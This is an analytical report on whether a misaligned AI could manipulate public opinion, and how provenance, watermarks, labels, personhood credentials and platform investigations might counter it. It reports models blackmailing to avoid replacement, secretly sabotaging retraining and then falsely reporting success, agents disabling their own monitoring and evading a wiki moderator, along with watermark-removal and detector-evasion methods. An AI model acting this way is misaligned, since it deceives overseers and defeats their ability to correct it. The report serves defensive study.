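Analysts can usually list a state's interests in advance. When a fake news site accuses Armenia's prime minister of giving away territory, only a few governments stand to gain, and the same stories tend to return in later campaigns. A misaligned AI's aim might be an accident of training that its developer has never noticed, so investigators would have no list of suspects or familiar story to look for.

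It is reasonable to guess that a misaligned AI that plans ahead would have reason to resist inspection and retraining, since either could stop it from pursuing almost any aim. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue similarly in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a misaligned system might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. If so, what it says about its own oversight is the first place to look for a slant.

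Some laboratory results fit this guess. In a test summarised by the software developer Simon Willison, Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025, extended the work to 16 models from several companies and found blackmail in others too. Its researchers had closed off every harmless way for the models to reach their goals, and they noted that models generally preferred ethical options when they had any. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time, and has since reported substantial progress in reducing it in the original tests.

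Lynch and colleagues found something closer to resistance to human decisions. They placed Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional research team that was about to train away a model's ability to report on its own internal states. In the team's invented message history, Gemini had objected twice and then lost permission to post. In one run, it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert its colleagues, who would restart the job. Instead, it secretly replaced a key file with zeros, so the training ran without the intended effect, and then reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked specific questions about the run.

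Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened secretly in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one of 20. The other ten models never did in 200 combined runs, though most sometimes interfered openly. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produced failures, and Gemini's output mentioned in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test.

Real incidents are harder to interpret. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent removed a monitoring tool while moving a program, to match a reference version, and then falsely told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, or pushing too hard to finish a task, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

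The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly could not establish how far agents that took real-world actions during one of its cyber tests had believed the situation was fictional. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that agents can cause damage without any agenda of their own, because a broad goal and access to the real world are enough. The same would apply to persuasion, where an agent that has to get a proposal approved might mislead the person approving it without having any goal beyond the task.

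### Traces and punishment

A state's campaign leaves public traces that outsiders such as DFRLab can use to connect one fake site to the next. An AI assistant's conversations are private, so outsiders see almost nothing, but the developer may have a complete record. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

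METR relies mostly on what companies publish and cannot rule out worse cases that companies missed or did not disclose. OpenAI's October disclosure shows that agents sometimes weaken the monitoring around them. Even so, an investigator with full access to a developer's logs would start with far better evidence than anyone had about Storm-1516. But that access is hard to get, because the company may have commercial reasons to keep an embarrassing finding quiet.

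Punishment also deters states and AIs differently. A government caught interfering in another country's election risks sanctions and damaged relations, and it can weigh those consequences beforehand. An AI has no trade or diplomatic relations to lose. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but a model that acts to avoid replacement might respond to that threat by hiding its behaviour. In the blackmail experiments, the prospect of replacement helped trigger the blackmail. Fines on the developer are more likely to be an effective deterrent, since a company can calculate what a scandal would cost it.

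### The record outside the laboratory

The best-known attack by an AI agent on a person took place in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an account called crabby-rathbun. Willison (2026) reports that the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The post, signed MJ Rathbun, complained of "gatekeeping" and said that Shambaugh had rejected the code because an AI had written it.

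Shambaugh believes the agent researched him and published the post without human direction, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*. There was reason to doubt this. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent and pointed out that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had clearly come from humans pretending to be AI. As the headline indicates, Ars Technica withdrew its own report on the affair because it contained quotations invented by an AI.

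The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not explicitly call for such a post. That makes Shambaugh's account the more likely one, if the owner shared the real instructions and added none during the dispute. Either way, it was one post against one person, intended to reverse one decision.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) rated this the most serious of the 698 incidents they found between October 2025 and March 2026. They collected 3.4 million posts from X that contained screenshots or links to AI conversations, then used language models to discard jokes, ordinary errors and weak evidence. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing such behaviour rose 1.7-fold. They found no catastrophic incident, and 516 of the 698 received the lowest qualifying score. Their method could easily miss a persuasion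 campaign because it finds behaviour that users noticed and complained about, and people who have been successfully manipulated don't usually post about it.

The nearest thing to a mass action by AI agents did not involve persuasion. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was training began posting in May 2026 on DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers. The agents were working on web research tasks, apparently under a time limit, and left one another answers. A human moderator started removing the pages as spam on 2 June. Two weeks later, the agents made about 13,000 edits in seven days. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they created backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ".

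Apart from a last flurry in early July, the edits stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI intervened. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, the activity went undetected until late August, so the moderator had evidently cleaned up the pages without anyone outside recognising what was behind the edits. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, found unpublished page edits by OpenAI agents and attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. Some agents had left notes about their tasks on a public notepad, but this did not appear to lead to coordination.

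Large numbers of AI agents can therefore fill a public site with text, work together and adapt when somebody tries to stop them. They did this to finish their assigned tasks, and there is no sign that they wanted to change what any human believed. No persuasion campaign has come to light, but this is only moderately reassuring because the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like an ordinary security incident. OpenAI acknowledged this gap in its response to the wiki reports, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces.

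### The argument for very strong AI persuasion

MacAskill and Moorhouse briefly argue that AI could become far more persuasive than anything people have faced before. They point to the money already spent on persuasion, which they estimate at perhaps $10 billion a year for propaganda and hundreds of billions for digital advertising, where quick feedback shows advertisers what works. Once AI can write fluent, narrowly targeted arguments for false claims, anyone will have the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers. People without strong defences may then come to believe more falsehoods.

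Companies do spend money on persuasion, but they pay for results they can measure, such as clicks and purchases, which are very different from lasting changes of belief. In the 2025 UK experiments, training models specifically to persuade made openly available models more persuasive but had little effect on commercial ones. A misaligned AI could benefit from commercial spending without a budget of its own, because if developers train assistants to sell things, the assistants could use the same skill for other ends.

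AI can already write fluent arguments for almost any position and has beaten elite debaters, so the army of experts is a fair description. There is less evidence for narrow targeting. The experiments mostly concerned policies on which reasonable people disagree, so they provide little evidence about what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "the wildest falsehoods". The pair cite one study of deeply held beliefs, in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20% for a couple of months. GPT-4 was arguing for the truth, and apparently persuaded people by supplying relevant facts. An AI arguing for a falsehood would have to invent its facts, though in later experiments people barely noticed when it did.

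The last step of the argument, from hearing false claims to believing them, is limited by the shortage of willing listeners. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that an advanced AI might get around this by searching for harmful ideas that believers pass on to others, as they did for centuries with the belief in witches. The AI wouldn't need to talk to every voter if people repeated its message to each other. No experiment has tested whether AI can design such a message.

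MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that a model's persuasiveness rises with the logarithm of its size, so each tenfold increase in size adds about the same amount. They estimate that training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, grows more than tenfold a year. At the rate the UK experiments found, the persuasive effect of a conversation would grow by about 1.6 points a year, or 8 points over five years. This estimate is rough, because the experiments counted raw computing power and post-training mattered more than size. It suggests steady growth, and a sudden leap to irresistible persuasion would need some new ability that the trend doesn't capture.

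MacAskill and Moorhouse also think AI could have mixed effects, though they expect it to improve human reasoning overall. People who expect AI to argue brilliantly for anything may stop listening to it, which would protect them from manipulation but also make them ignore good advice. AI fact-checkers could expose false claims, and customers will probably prefer honest models. Their optimism about customers is less convincing for slanted answers than for false ones, because people may never notice what an assistant leaves out and so would have no reason to stop using it.

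### Reasons to doubt that an AI would run such a campaign

An AI has no legal identity or money of its own, so it can't openly hire a marketing firm or sign an advertising contract, as a state's agents can. This would seriously hinder a campaign like Storm-1516. But the Matplotlib agent managed with a code-sharing account and a blog, the wiki agents used a free public site, and an assistant with millions of users already has an audience.

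A stronger reason for doubt is that most leading models run on computers that their developers control. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the company monitors the full records of such models in internal use, including their chains of thought, the text in which they reason before answering. The developer could therefore see an AI planning a campaign there. But this protection is weakening. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company's own tests found that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes a race between models becoming safer and models becoming harder to watch. Monitoring for sabotage may also miss a mild political slant, because a slant requires no planning and no single answer breaks a rule.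 Anyone can also download an openly available model and run it without monitoring.

Other AI systems could expose a manipulative one. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI checkers to point out subtle manipulation, including by other AIs. The sabotage tests give this some support. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened secretly in more than half its runs, while ten of the twelve models never did. If models from different companies fail in different ways, one can check another. A checker helps less if it comes from the same developer as the suspect model or was trained on its output.

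Persuasion might not be the easiest way for an AI to achieve its aim. In the fictional research team, Gemini turned to replacing the file after its objections had failed. ABC News reports that earlier in 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone directing them to. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to be good at exploiting loopholes, setting opponents against each other and finding material for blackmail. Changing public opinion is slow by comparison, and the effects fade. This makes a mass campaign less likely, though it doesn't make a misaligned AI any safer. It also suggests that the AI would aim any persuasion at the few people who stand in its way.

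### One bill, two attackers

Suppose a parliament is debating a bill that would require AI developers to let outside inspectors examine their systems. A foreign government wants to defeat the bill because its own AI companies sell products in the country.

Its contractors build a copy of a national newspaper's website and publish a forged letter in which the bill's sponsor promises the inspection contract to her brother. Content provenance could help here if readers or platforms notice that the newspaper's signature is missing. Hundreds of fake accounts then spread the letter, and platform integrity teams could detect them. Readers with some training in media literacy might check whether the real newspaper carried the story. If the parliament had convened a citizens' assembly on the bill, a member who raised the letter would hear other people question it. Investigators might later trace the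 campaign to the state behind it, and the government could respond with sanctions.

Suppose instead that training has made a popular assistant tend to argue against inspections of AI systems. A voter asks it about the bill. It answers accurately that inspections would cost money and might leak trade secrets, but it leaves out the failures that inspectors would look for. A Content Credential would correctly name the assistant as the author, and there are no fake accounts to remove. A reader who checks each claim will find it true, so media literacy helps only if it includes asking someone else what is missing. A citizens' assembly could supply the missing arguments, unless its members and organisers had all prepared with the same assistant.

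Few voters would ask about such a bill, so the greater danger is in the committee that decides on it. Imagine 21 members who favour the bill by 14 to 7, which means that four supporters must change sides to defeat it. Seven of the 14 rely on briefings that their staff draft with AI, and each slanted briefing has a 10% chance of changing its reader's vote. If seven unrelated assistants wrote the briefings, and each succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least four switches would be:

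**P = Σ C(7, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁷⁻ᵏ, for k = 4 to 7 ≈ 0.0027**

That is about 1 in 370. If one assistant wrote all seven briefings, and its argument convinced either every reader or none, the chance would be 10%. Real readers differ, so the actual chance would fall between these figures, but a comfortable majority offers much less protection when everyone's adviser makes the same mistake. Provenance and integrity teams would not help here, but staff who know to look for omissions would, as would a hearing in which supporters of the bill could answer the briefings.

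The slant would also be fairly easy to test for. A journalist could ask the assistant about outside inspection of food factories or nuclear plants, then compare its answers with those it gives about AI. Because every copy shares the fault, a few hundred questions might be enough to show that it lists the benefits of inspection for other industries but not for AI. A model that behaved differently with a committee clerk than with a journalist would be harder to catch. Even after finding the slant, an outsider couldn't tell whether training had produced it by accident or the company had ordered the slant to protect its business. Finding out would require access to the developer's records, which the bill would provide.

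## Can proof of origin stop manipulation by an AI?

Proof of origin can expose forged evidence and impersonation, whether they come from a state or an AI. It does little against an argument that is true but selective. In the best experiment so far, labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. Even the protection against forgery is patchy, because one company has to attach the proof, others have to preserve it, and a platform has to display it.

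### How a Content Credential works

A camera that supports Content Credentials writes a record of claims about a picture, such as when it was taken and with what device. AI image generators can write such records too. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), their records include a statement that AI made the file.

The camera then adds a hash of the picture to the record, so that the record matches only that picture. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same hash.

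Next, the camera signs the record with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but producing it requires the private key.

A signature alone doesn't show whose key made it, so the camera adds a certificate. In it, an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to a particular product or company. A higher authority may vouch for the first, and so on up to an authority on C2PA's public Trust List.

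A website or program that displays the picture can then check two things, where H is the hash function:

**H(picture) = hash in the record**

**Verify(public key, record, signature) = true**

It also checks whether the certificates lead to the Trust List. If a forger swaps the picture, the new one fails the hash check, and changing the hash to match invalidates the signature. The forger could sign a new record with a different key, but the certificate would no longer identify the newspaper's camera. C2PA's guidance calls a credential "valid" if it is intact, even if the signer is unknown, and "trusted" if the signer is also on the list.

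Readers can easily mistake "valid" for "true". The operators of armeniadaily.am, the fake news site in the Storm-1516 campaigns, could have signed the pictures in their invented stories and obtained a "valid" result. A reader who made that mistake would be worse off than one who had never checked.

Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that even a trusted signature doesn't prove that content is true. Their study comes from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA. RT's bus advertisement about Iraq would have passed every check, because RT really made it. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance. They want manufacturers to add secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware that shield the signing key from tampering. Someone could still use a secure camera to photograph a fake image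 on a screen.

A missing credential proves even less. Taking a screenshot removes the record, as does exporting the file through many ordinary programs. By May 2026, only 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance tests, although other products use the standard without having been tested. Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* reports that participants at a June event found the standard difficult to implement. Yet Kaye and Dixon write in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* that the absence of a credential can lower trust. A witness who films a police beating on an old phone could therefore look less credible than a ministry with new cameras.

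### Watermarks, and why text is hard to mark

An invisible watermark hides a signal in the content itself. For images, systems such as Google DeepMind's SynthID slightly change the pixels in ways that a detector can pick up but people can't see. Watermarks can survive a screenshot, unlike Content Credentials, but hold very little data. Young and colleagues recommend combining the two, so that the watermark carries an identification number that links to a signed record stored elsewhere.

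Attackers can sometimes remove a watermark or add a false one. If a detector is public, they can keep altering an image and resubmitting it until the detector no longer finds a watermark. Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. Someone could take a genuine photograph of a minister accepting a bribe, use an AI tool to retouch a corner of the wallpaper, and circulate the result with an accurate label showing that AI had altered it. Many viewers would dismiss the whole picture. The study therefore recommends that verification sites show which part of an image has changed.

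Plain text is harder to protect because it has no pixels to adjust. A PDF can carry a Content Credential, but the credential disappears when someone copies the words into a post. Developers instead hide the signal in the choice of words, a method that Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains.

Often two words, such as "overcast" and "grey", would work equally well in a language model's text. Normally the choice between them is random. With a watermark, software calculates the choice from a secret key and the preceding few words. The result still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check how often the text matches it.

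In a simplified version with two equally good words at each choice, human writing would agree with the key about half the time. If a text agrees at c of its n choices, the chance that human writing would agree at least as often is:

**P = Σ C(n, k) × 0.5ⁿ, for k = c to n**

Suppose someone has edited a watermarked text until only 65% of the choices agree with the watermark. With 100 choices, the chance of a coincidence is about 1 in 570. With 20 choices, it is about 1 in 8, which is far too high to justify accusing anyone of using AI.

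Short posts are therefore hard to mark. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters of the EU's transparency code settled on a threshold of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) after discussing it with the main AI providers. Many social media posts are shorter than that. The AI that out-argued champion debaters averaged 294 words per reply, so its messages would be long enough. But factual writing leaves fewer free choices of words, and dense factual claims made many of the AI persuaders effective, so some of the most persuasive text may carry a weaker watermark.

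Rewriting every sentence removes the watermark. Each developer also has its own key, so a detector for Claude doesn't work on text from another company's model. A propagandist can avoid watermarks by downloading an open model that doesn't add them.

Watermarks may be slightly harder to avoid for a misaligned AI running on its developer's servers than for a state. The software that picks each word applies the watermark, and the model cannot turn it off. To remove it, the model would need another system or a person to rewrite the text. However, the developer should already have logs of what the model wrote, so the watermark may add little.

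### How often platforms show the marks

Readers benefit from a mark only if a platform detects it and tells them. The online publication Indicator, which investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms do so in 2025 by publishing 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on five of them. The platforms correctly labelled only 169 posts, about a third. Pinterest did best at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, while TikTok labelled videos from its in-app tool and no others.

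IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, dates the second audit to March 2026. The audit covered more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had improved.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Whose content it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of Google's and OpenAI's, none of Meta's |
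| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About half | All of OpenAI's, none of Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | None of Meta's |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Some of Meta's |

IPTC attributes many of the failures to incompatible formats. Meta writes its AI notice into ordinary photo metadata, while Google and OpenAI use different versions of the Content Credentials standard. LinkedIn apparently reads only Content Credentials, and Instagram only ordinary metadata. Engineers could fix this fairly easily, so the low scores suggest weak effort more than a hard technical problem.

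Patchy labels also make unlabelled content harder to judge. Suppose that 20% of the images in a feed are AI-made and that the platform never labels a real photograph as AI-made. At LinkedIn's rate, about 8% of the unlabelled images would still be AI-made. At Instagram's rate the figure would be 18%, so close to the 20% in the whole feed that a viewer could infer almost nothing from a missing label. Both figures are too low for a feed under attack, because the audits used tools from large companies that have promised to help, while a forger would choose a tool that leaves no mark.

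### What the law now requires

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required clear labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text published on matters of public interest. It also requires that users be told when they are talking to a chatbot. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) describes a voluntary code that explains how to comply, which around 190 organisations have signed. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), systems already on sale had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

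California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same August day. Developers must put hidden provenance data in the images, video and audio that their systems generate, and give the public a free tool to check for it. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that these duties do not cover text. The law originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, but Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that an amendment removed this threshold on 30 September. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced a ban on deleting digital watermarks.

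California plans to address the gap that Indicator found. Amendments passed in 2025 to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* will require large platforms to handle provenance data from January 2027. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), websites that offer AI models for download will also be barred from knowingly hosting a generative model that omits the required marks. But people who already have copies of such a model can keep using them, and foreign websites may ignore the rule.

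These laws mainly affect companies that intend to comply. The threat of a fine in California won't make Storm-1516's contractors label their forgeries. The developer of a popular assistant probably will comply, so the labelling rules would also cover a misaligned AI running on its servers. But the EU's rule on text applies to what people publish, so a slanted briefing that an assistant writes for one official would need no public label. The official would know that an AI had written it and might trust it anyway.

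### Do labels make people harder to persuade?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling readers who wrote a message changes how much it persuades them. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o on one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label.

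The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label did not significantly change that shift compared with no label (+0.11 points, 95% interval −1.73 to +1.96). Even at the bottom of that interval, the label would remove less than a fifth of the message's effect. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

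Disbelief can't explain the result, because 94.6% of participants who saw the AI label believed it. When the researchers excluded participants who hadn't believed their label, text labelled as AI-written was 1.82 points less persuasive than text labelled as human-written, a difference just short of statistical significance. It was still no less persuasive than unlabelled text, and most human writing is unlabelled. Older participants were less persuaded by text labelled as AI-written than by text labelled as written by a human expert.

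The 9.74 points are a before-and-after change rather than a comparison with people who read something unrelated, so part of the shift may come from asking the same question twice. That problem doesn't affect the comparison between labels. The label's wording matters more, since Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, notes that it described an expert AI trained in US policy, which may have sounded like a recommendation. The researchers also chose issues on which few people hold firm views and corrected factual errors in the text. A plain warning on a misleading message about immigration could have a different effect.

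Other experiments have found a penalty for AI authorship. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them. But Gallegos and colleagues cite evidence that people's ratings of how persuasive an argument is often don't match whether it changes their minds.

Labels might have more influence on whether people listen. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described a campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain, varying whether a human or a chatbot would conduct it. In both countries, people found the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy. They also expected less benefit from it, trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future contact.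 However, they were only imagining the contact, and the chatbot did not consistently make them less willing to take part in it. If people avoided labelled AI campaigners in practice, labels would reduce the campaigners' reach without making anyone harder to persuade in conversation.

That mechanism offers little protection against manipulation by an assistant, since its users have already chosen to talk to an AI. Participants in the eight-week field experiment knew they were talking to an AI, so an "AI-generated" label would have added no information, and the open conversation still changed many of their views.

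### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Content Credentials and watermarks apply to files and text, while personhood credentials apply to accounts. A personhood credential would let someone prove that they are a real person without revealing who they are. It is meant to stop one operator from posing as many people.

An issuer, perhaps a government office, first checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. It might inspect identity documents or scan the applicant's iris. The applicant's phone then creates a secret number, and the issuer signs a credential tied to that number without seeing it. When the person opens an account, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the website mathematically that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one.

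The phone also calculates a pseudonym for that website:

**pseudonym = H(secret number, website's name)**

A person who tried to open a second account on the same site would get the same pseudonym, so the site could refuse the account. On another site, the person would get a different pseudonym, so the two sites couldn't use pseudonyms to link the person's accounts. An operator who wanted 10,000 verified accounts on one platform would therefore need credentials from 10,000 people.

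Cryptography can hide people's identities from websites, but the issuer must still be able to recognise someone who applies twice. The issuer may therefore have to keep identity numbers or biometric data, which thieves could steal and governments could demand. A government that issues credentials could also refuse them to dissidents, and people without documents might be unable to get them. Strict limits on accounts would hurt people with good reasons for having two, such as a teacher who campaigns under a pseudonym or someone hiding from a violent former partner.

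A credential proves that a person enrolled, but it can't show who is typing now. Real people can rent out their accounts, and the Armenian campaigns already relied partly on commercial marketing accounts that had switched to politics. If each owner charged $20 a month, 10,000 accounts would cost $200,000 a month, which would deter a prankster but not a well-funded state. Platforms could demand a fresh face scan before every post, but that would considerably inconvenience everyone else, and an owner could still complete the scan and publish whatever the customer supplied.

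A misaligned AI might find it harder than a state to pay thousands of people, since it has no money of its own. But people increasingly give AI agents access to their accounts. The owner of the agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer could have supplied a genuine credential. A platform would have to look at how accounts behave to find the ones such an agent controls.

New California laws come close to a personhood requirement by specifying that public comments at local government meetings must come from real people rather than AI bots. A personhood credential could help a council enforce this online, but a resident could still read out a comment that an AI assistant had written. The council would know that a person had spoken but could not tell whether the opinion came from the person or the assistant.

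### Where the protection carries over

Proof-of-origin checks can expose a forged file whether a Russian contractor or a misaligned AI made it, provided that the supposed source normally signs its work and readers know to look for the signature.

This protection may be most useful inside organisations, where an AI is likely to interact with the few people whose decisions affect it. Young and colleagues point out that provenance tools can also help organisations prevent fraud and hold people accountable. An agent trying to delay its own retraining might forge a message from the head of safety or alter a test report. If staff signed such documents and checked the signatures before acting, the forgery would fail. A laboratory or ministry could require staff to do this, though public platforms may take years to reach the same level of consistency.

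However, AI agents increase the risk that forgeries will carry genuine signatures. A newsroom or laboratory that lets an AI prepare and publish documents may also let it use the signing software. An agent could also break into the system that holds the keys. Organisations can reduce this risk by storing keys where agents can't reach them and requiring a person to approve each important signature, although that person could still approve a document the AI had slanted.

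Proof of origin can't reveal what an honest-looking document leaves out. But a watermark could show that the seven slanted briefings on the inspection bill probably all came from the same assistant, as long as the staff had not rewritten them too heavily. The committee's clerk would then know that the briefings agreed because they had one source, and could ask someone else for another briefing.

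## Can platform integrity teams find a campaign that an AI runs?

Platform integrity teams usually find fake accounts by noticing that they behave too much alike. An AI could give every account its own voice and habits, so investigators would depend more on evidence outside the posts, such as servers, payments and the AI developer's records. Developers already use their records to catch people who misuse their models, sometimes before the first post appears. They would have less reason to publicise a campaign that the model itself ran.

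### How investigators connect accounts

One account that praises a politician proves nothing. Investigators look for groups of accounts that share something independent people would not share.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a typical network of about 70 fake local news sites. LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, used Claude to write and rewrite articles for them. The sites published at least 8,913 of these articles in about 20 languages. On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

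A short calculation shows why that timing is suspicious. If n sites each publish at a random moment in a period of length T, the chance that all of them fall within some window of length w is roughly:

**P ≈ n × (w / T)ⁿ⁻¹**

If five sites each publish an article at a random time during one day, the chance that all five publish within three minutes of each other is about 1 in 10 billion. But newsrooms react to the same events. If a news agency report prompted all five to publish within the same hour, the chance would rise to about 1 in 30,000, and coincidences that unlikely will happen regularly on a platform with millions of accounts. Almost identical wording makes an innocent explanation less likely, and investigators then look for further links.

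LKM registered the sites' domain names from France within ten weeks and hosted all the sites behind a single deployment, which tied them to one customer account. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the articles. Most of those accounts were created in June and July 2025, when the sites also appeared.

Payment records can identify the client behind a network, because somebody has to pay for domain names, servers and advertisements. Banks and hosting companies hold these records, and outsiders rarely see them. Anthropic saw signs that LKM's customers had a stake in the Congo conflict but could not confirm who they were.

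Operators also reveal themselves through language. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examines the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that people in Russia used ChatGPT to promote. One of its articles called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light. OpenAI checked 36 articles the institute credited to experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

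Some investigations start with a tip. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to a Russian using Claude to run propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's warning about a returning offender led Anthropic to a person producing fake grassroots posts in Kenya, 50 at a time.

### What operators now do with AI

EEAS found AI use in 147 of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025, or 27%, up from 41 incidents a year earlier. It judged much of the AI material to be low quality and found that few real users engaged with it. The operators mostly wanted a constant flow of content and did not carefully target particular audiences.

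A fake-news operation in Bangladesh shows how little labour an AI-run campaign can take. One person in the rural Gaibandha District wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py" that used Claude to generate batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image-generator prompts. The output supported the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories, which implies about a hundred batches. Another script queued the finished videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. The operator aimed the videos at villagers with limited literacy, noting that "no one knows the news is fake", and rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection.

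Anthropic linked a second operation, which relied on personal contact, to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. The operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told the agent that it was now this man, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that an AI was involved. The operators also analysed 51,944 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Because the Iranian government arrests its opponents, keeping such records is dangerous for these people even if the conversations persuade nobody.

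OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of China-based ChatGPT users who posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They probably worked for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. They posted the comments on X beside links to genuine news stories. They also uploaded to ChatGPT a work report that analysed how Facebook detects coordination and recommended having backup accounts and keeping each account's activity separate.

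### How far the operations spread

Investigators can rarely measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind, so they measure how far it spread. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* describes a six-step grading system that Ben Nimmo, a longtime investigator of influence operations, designed for this purpose. AI developers now use the system to rate their own cases.

| Category | How far the operation spread | Example |
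|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The data-centre comments |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | LKM's news sites; the cloned activist |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Bangladeshi videos; the fake think tank |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat the material | The Central African radio operation |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people repeat it | – |
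| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | – |

The Bangladeshi rating looks generous because Anthropic saw matching videos on several channels but found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those channels' audiences. AI helped the radio operation's staff write more, but the operation scored highest because it already reached listeners through a broadcaster that the Wagner Group had founded in 2017.

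The scale also works badly for operations that don't need to spread. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues for a new framework that covers individual conversations with an AI and slow integration into a community. The cloned activist case rates Category Two, for example, but that rating doesn't measure the danger to his contacts. An AI that privately persuaded a few members of a parliamentary committee might not register on the scale until they voted down a bill, and the operation would then jump straight to Category Six.

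### What an AI developer can see first

A social media company usually notices an operation after its posts start circulating. The developer of the AI that writes those posts may see the planning, the choice of targets and the first drafts, so it can sometimes ban the operator before the campaign reaches an audience.

Operators also tell an AI assistant things they would never post. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach Claude from a country where Anthropic blocks it, but then named their cities, institutions and job titles in conversation. In another case, a file of standing instructions, which no search of X would have found, listed senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended readers of the operation's reports.

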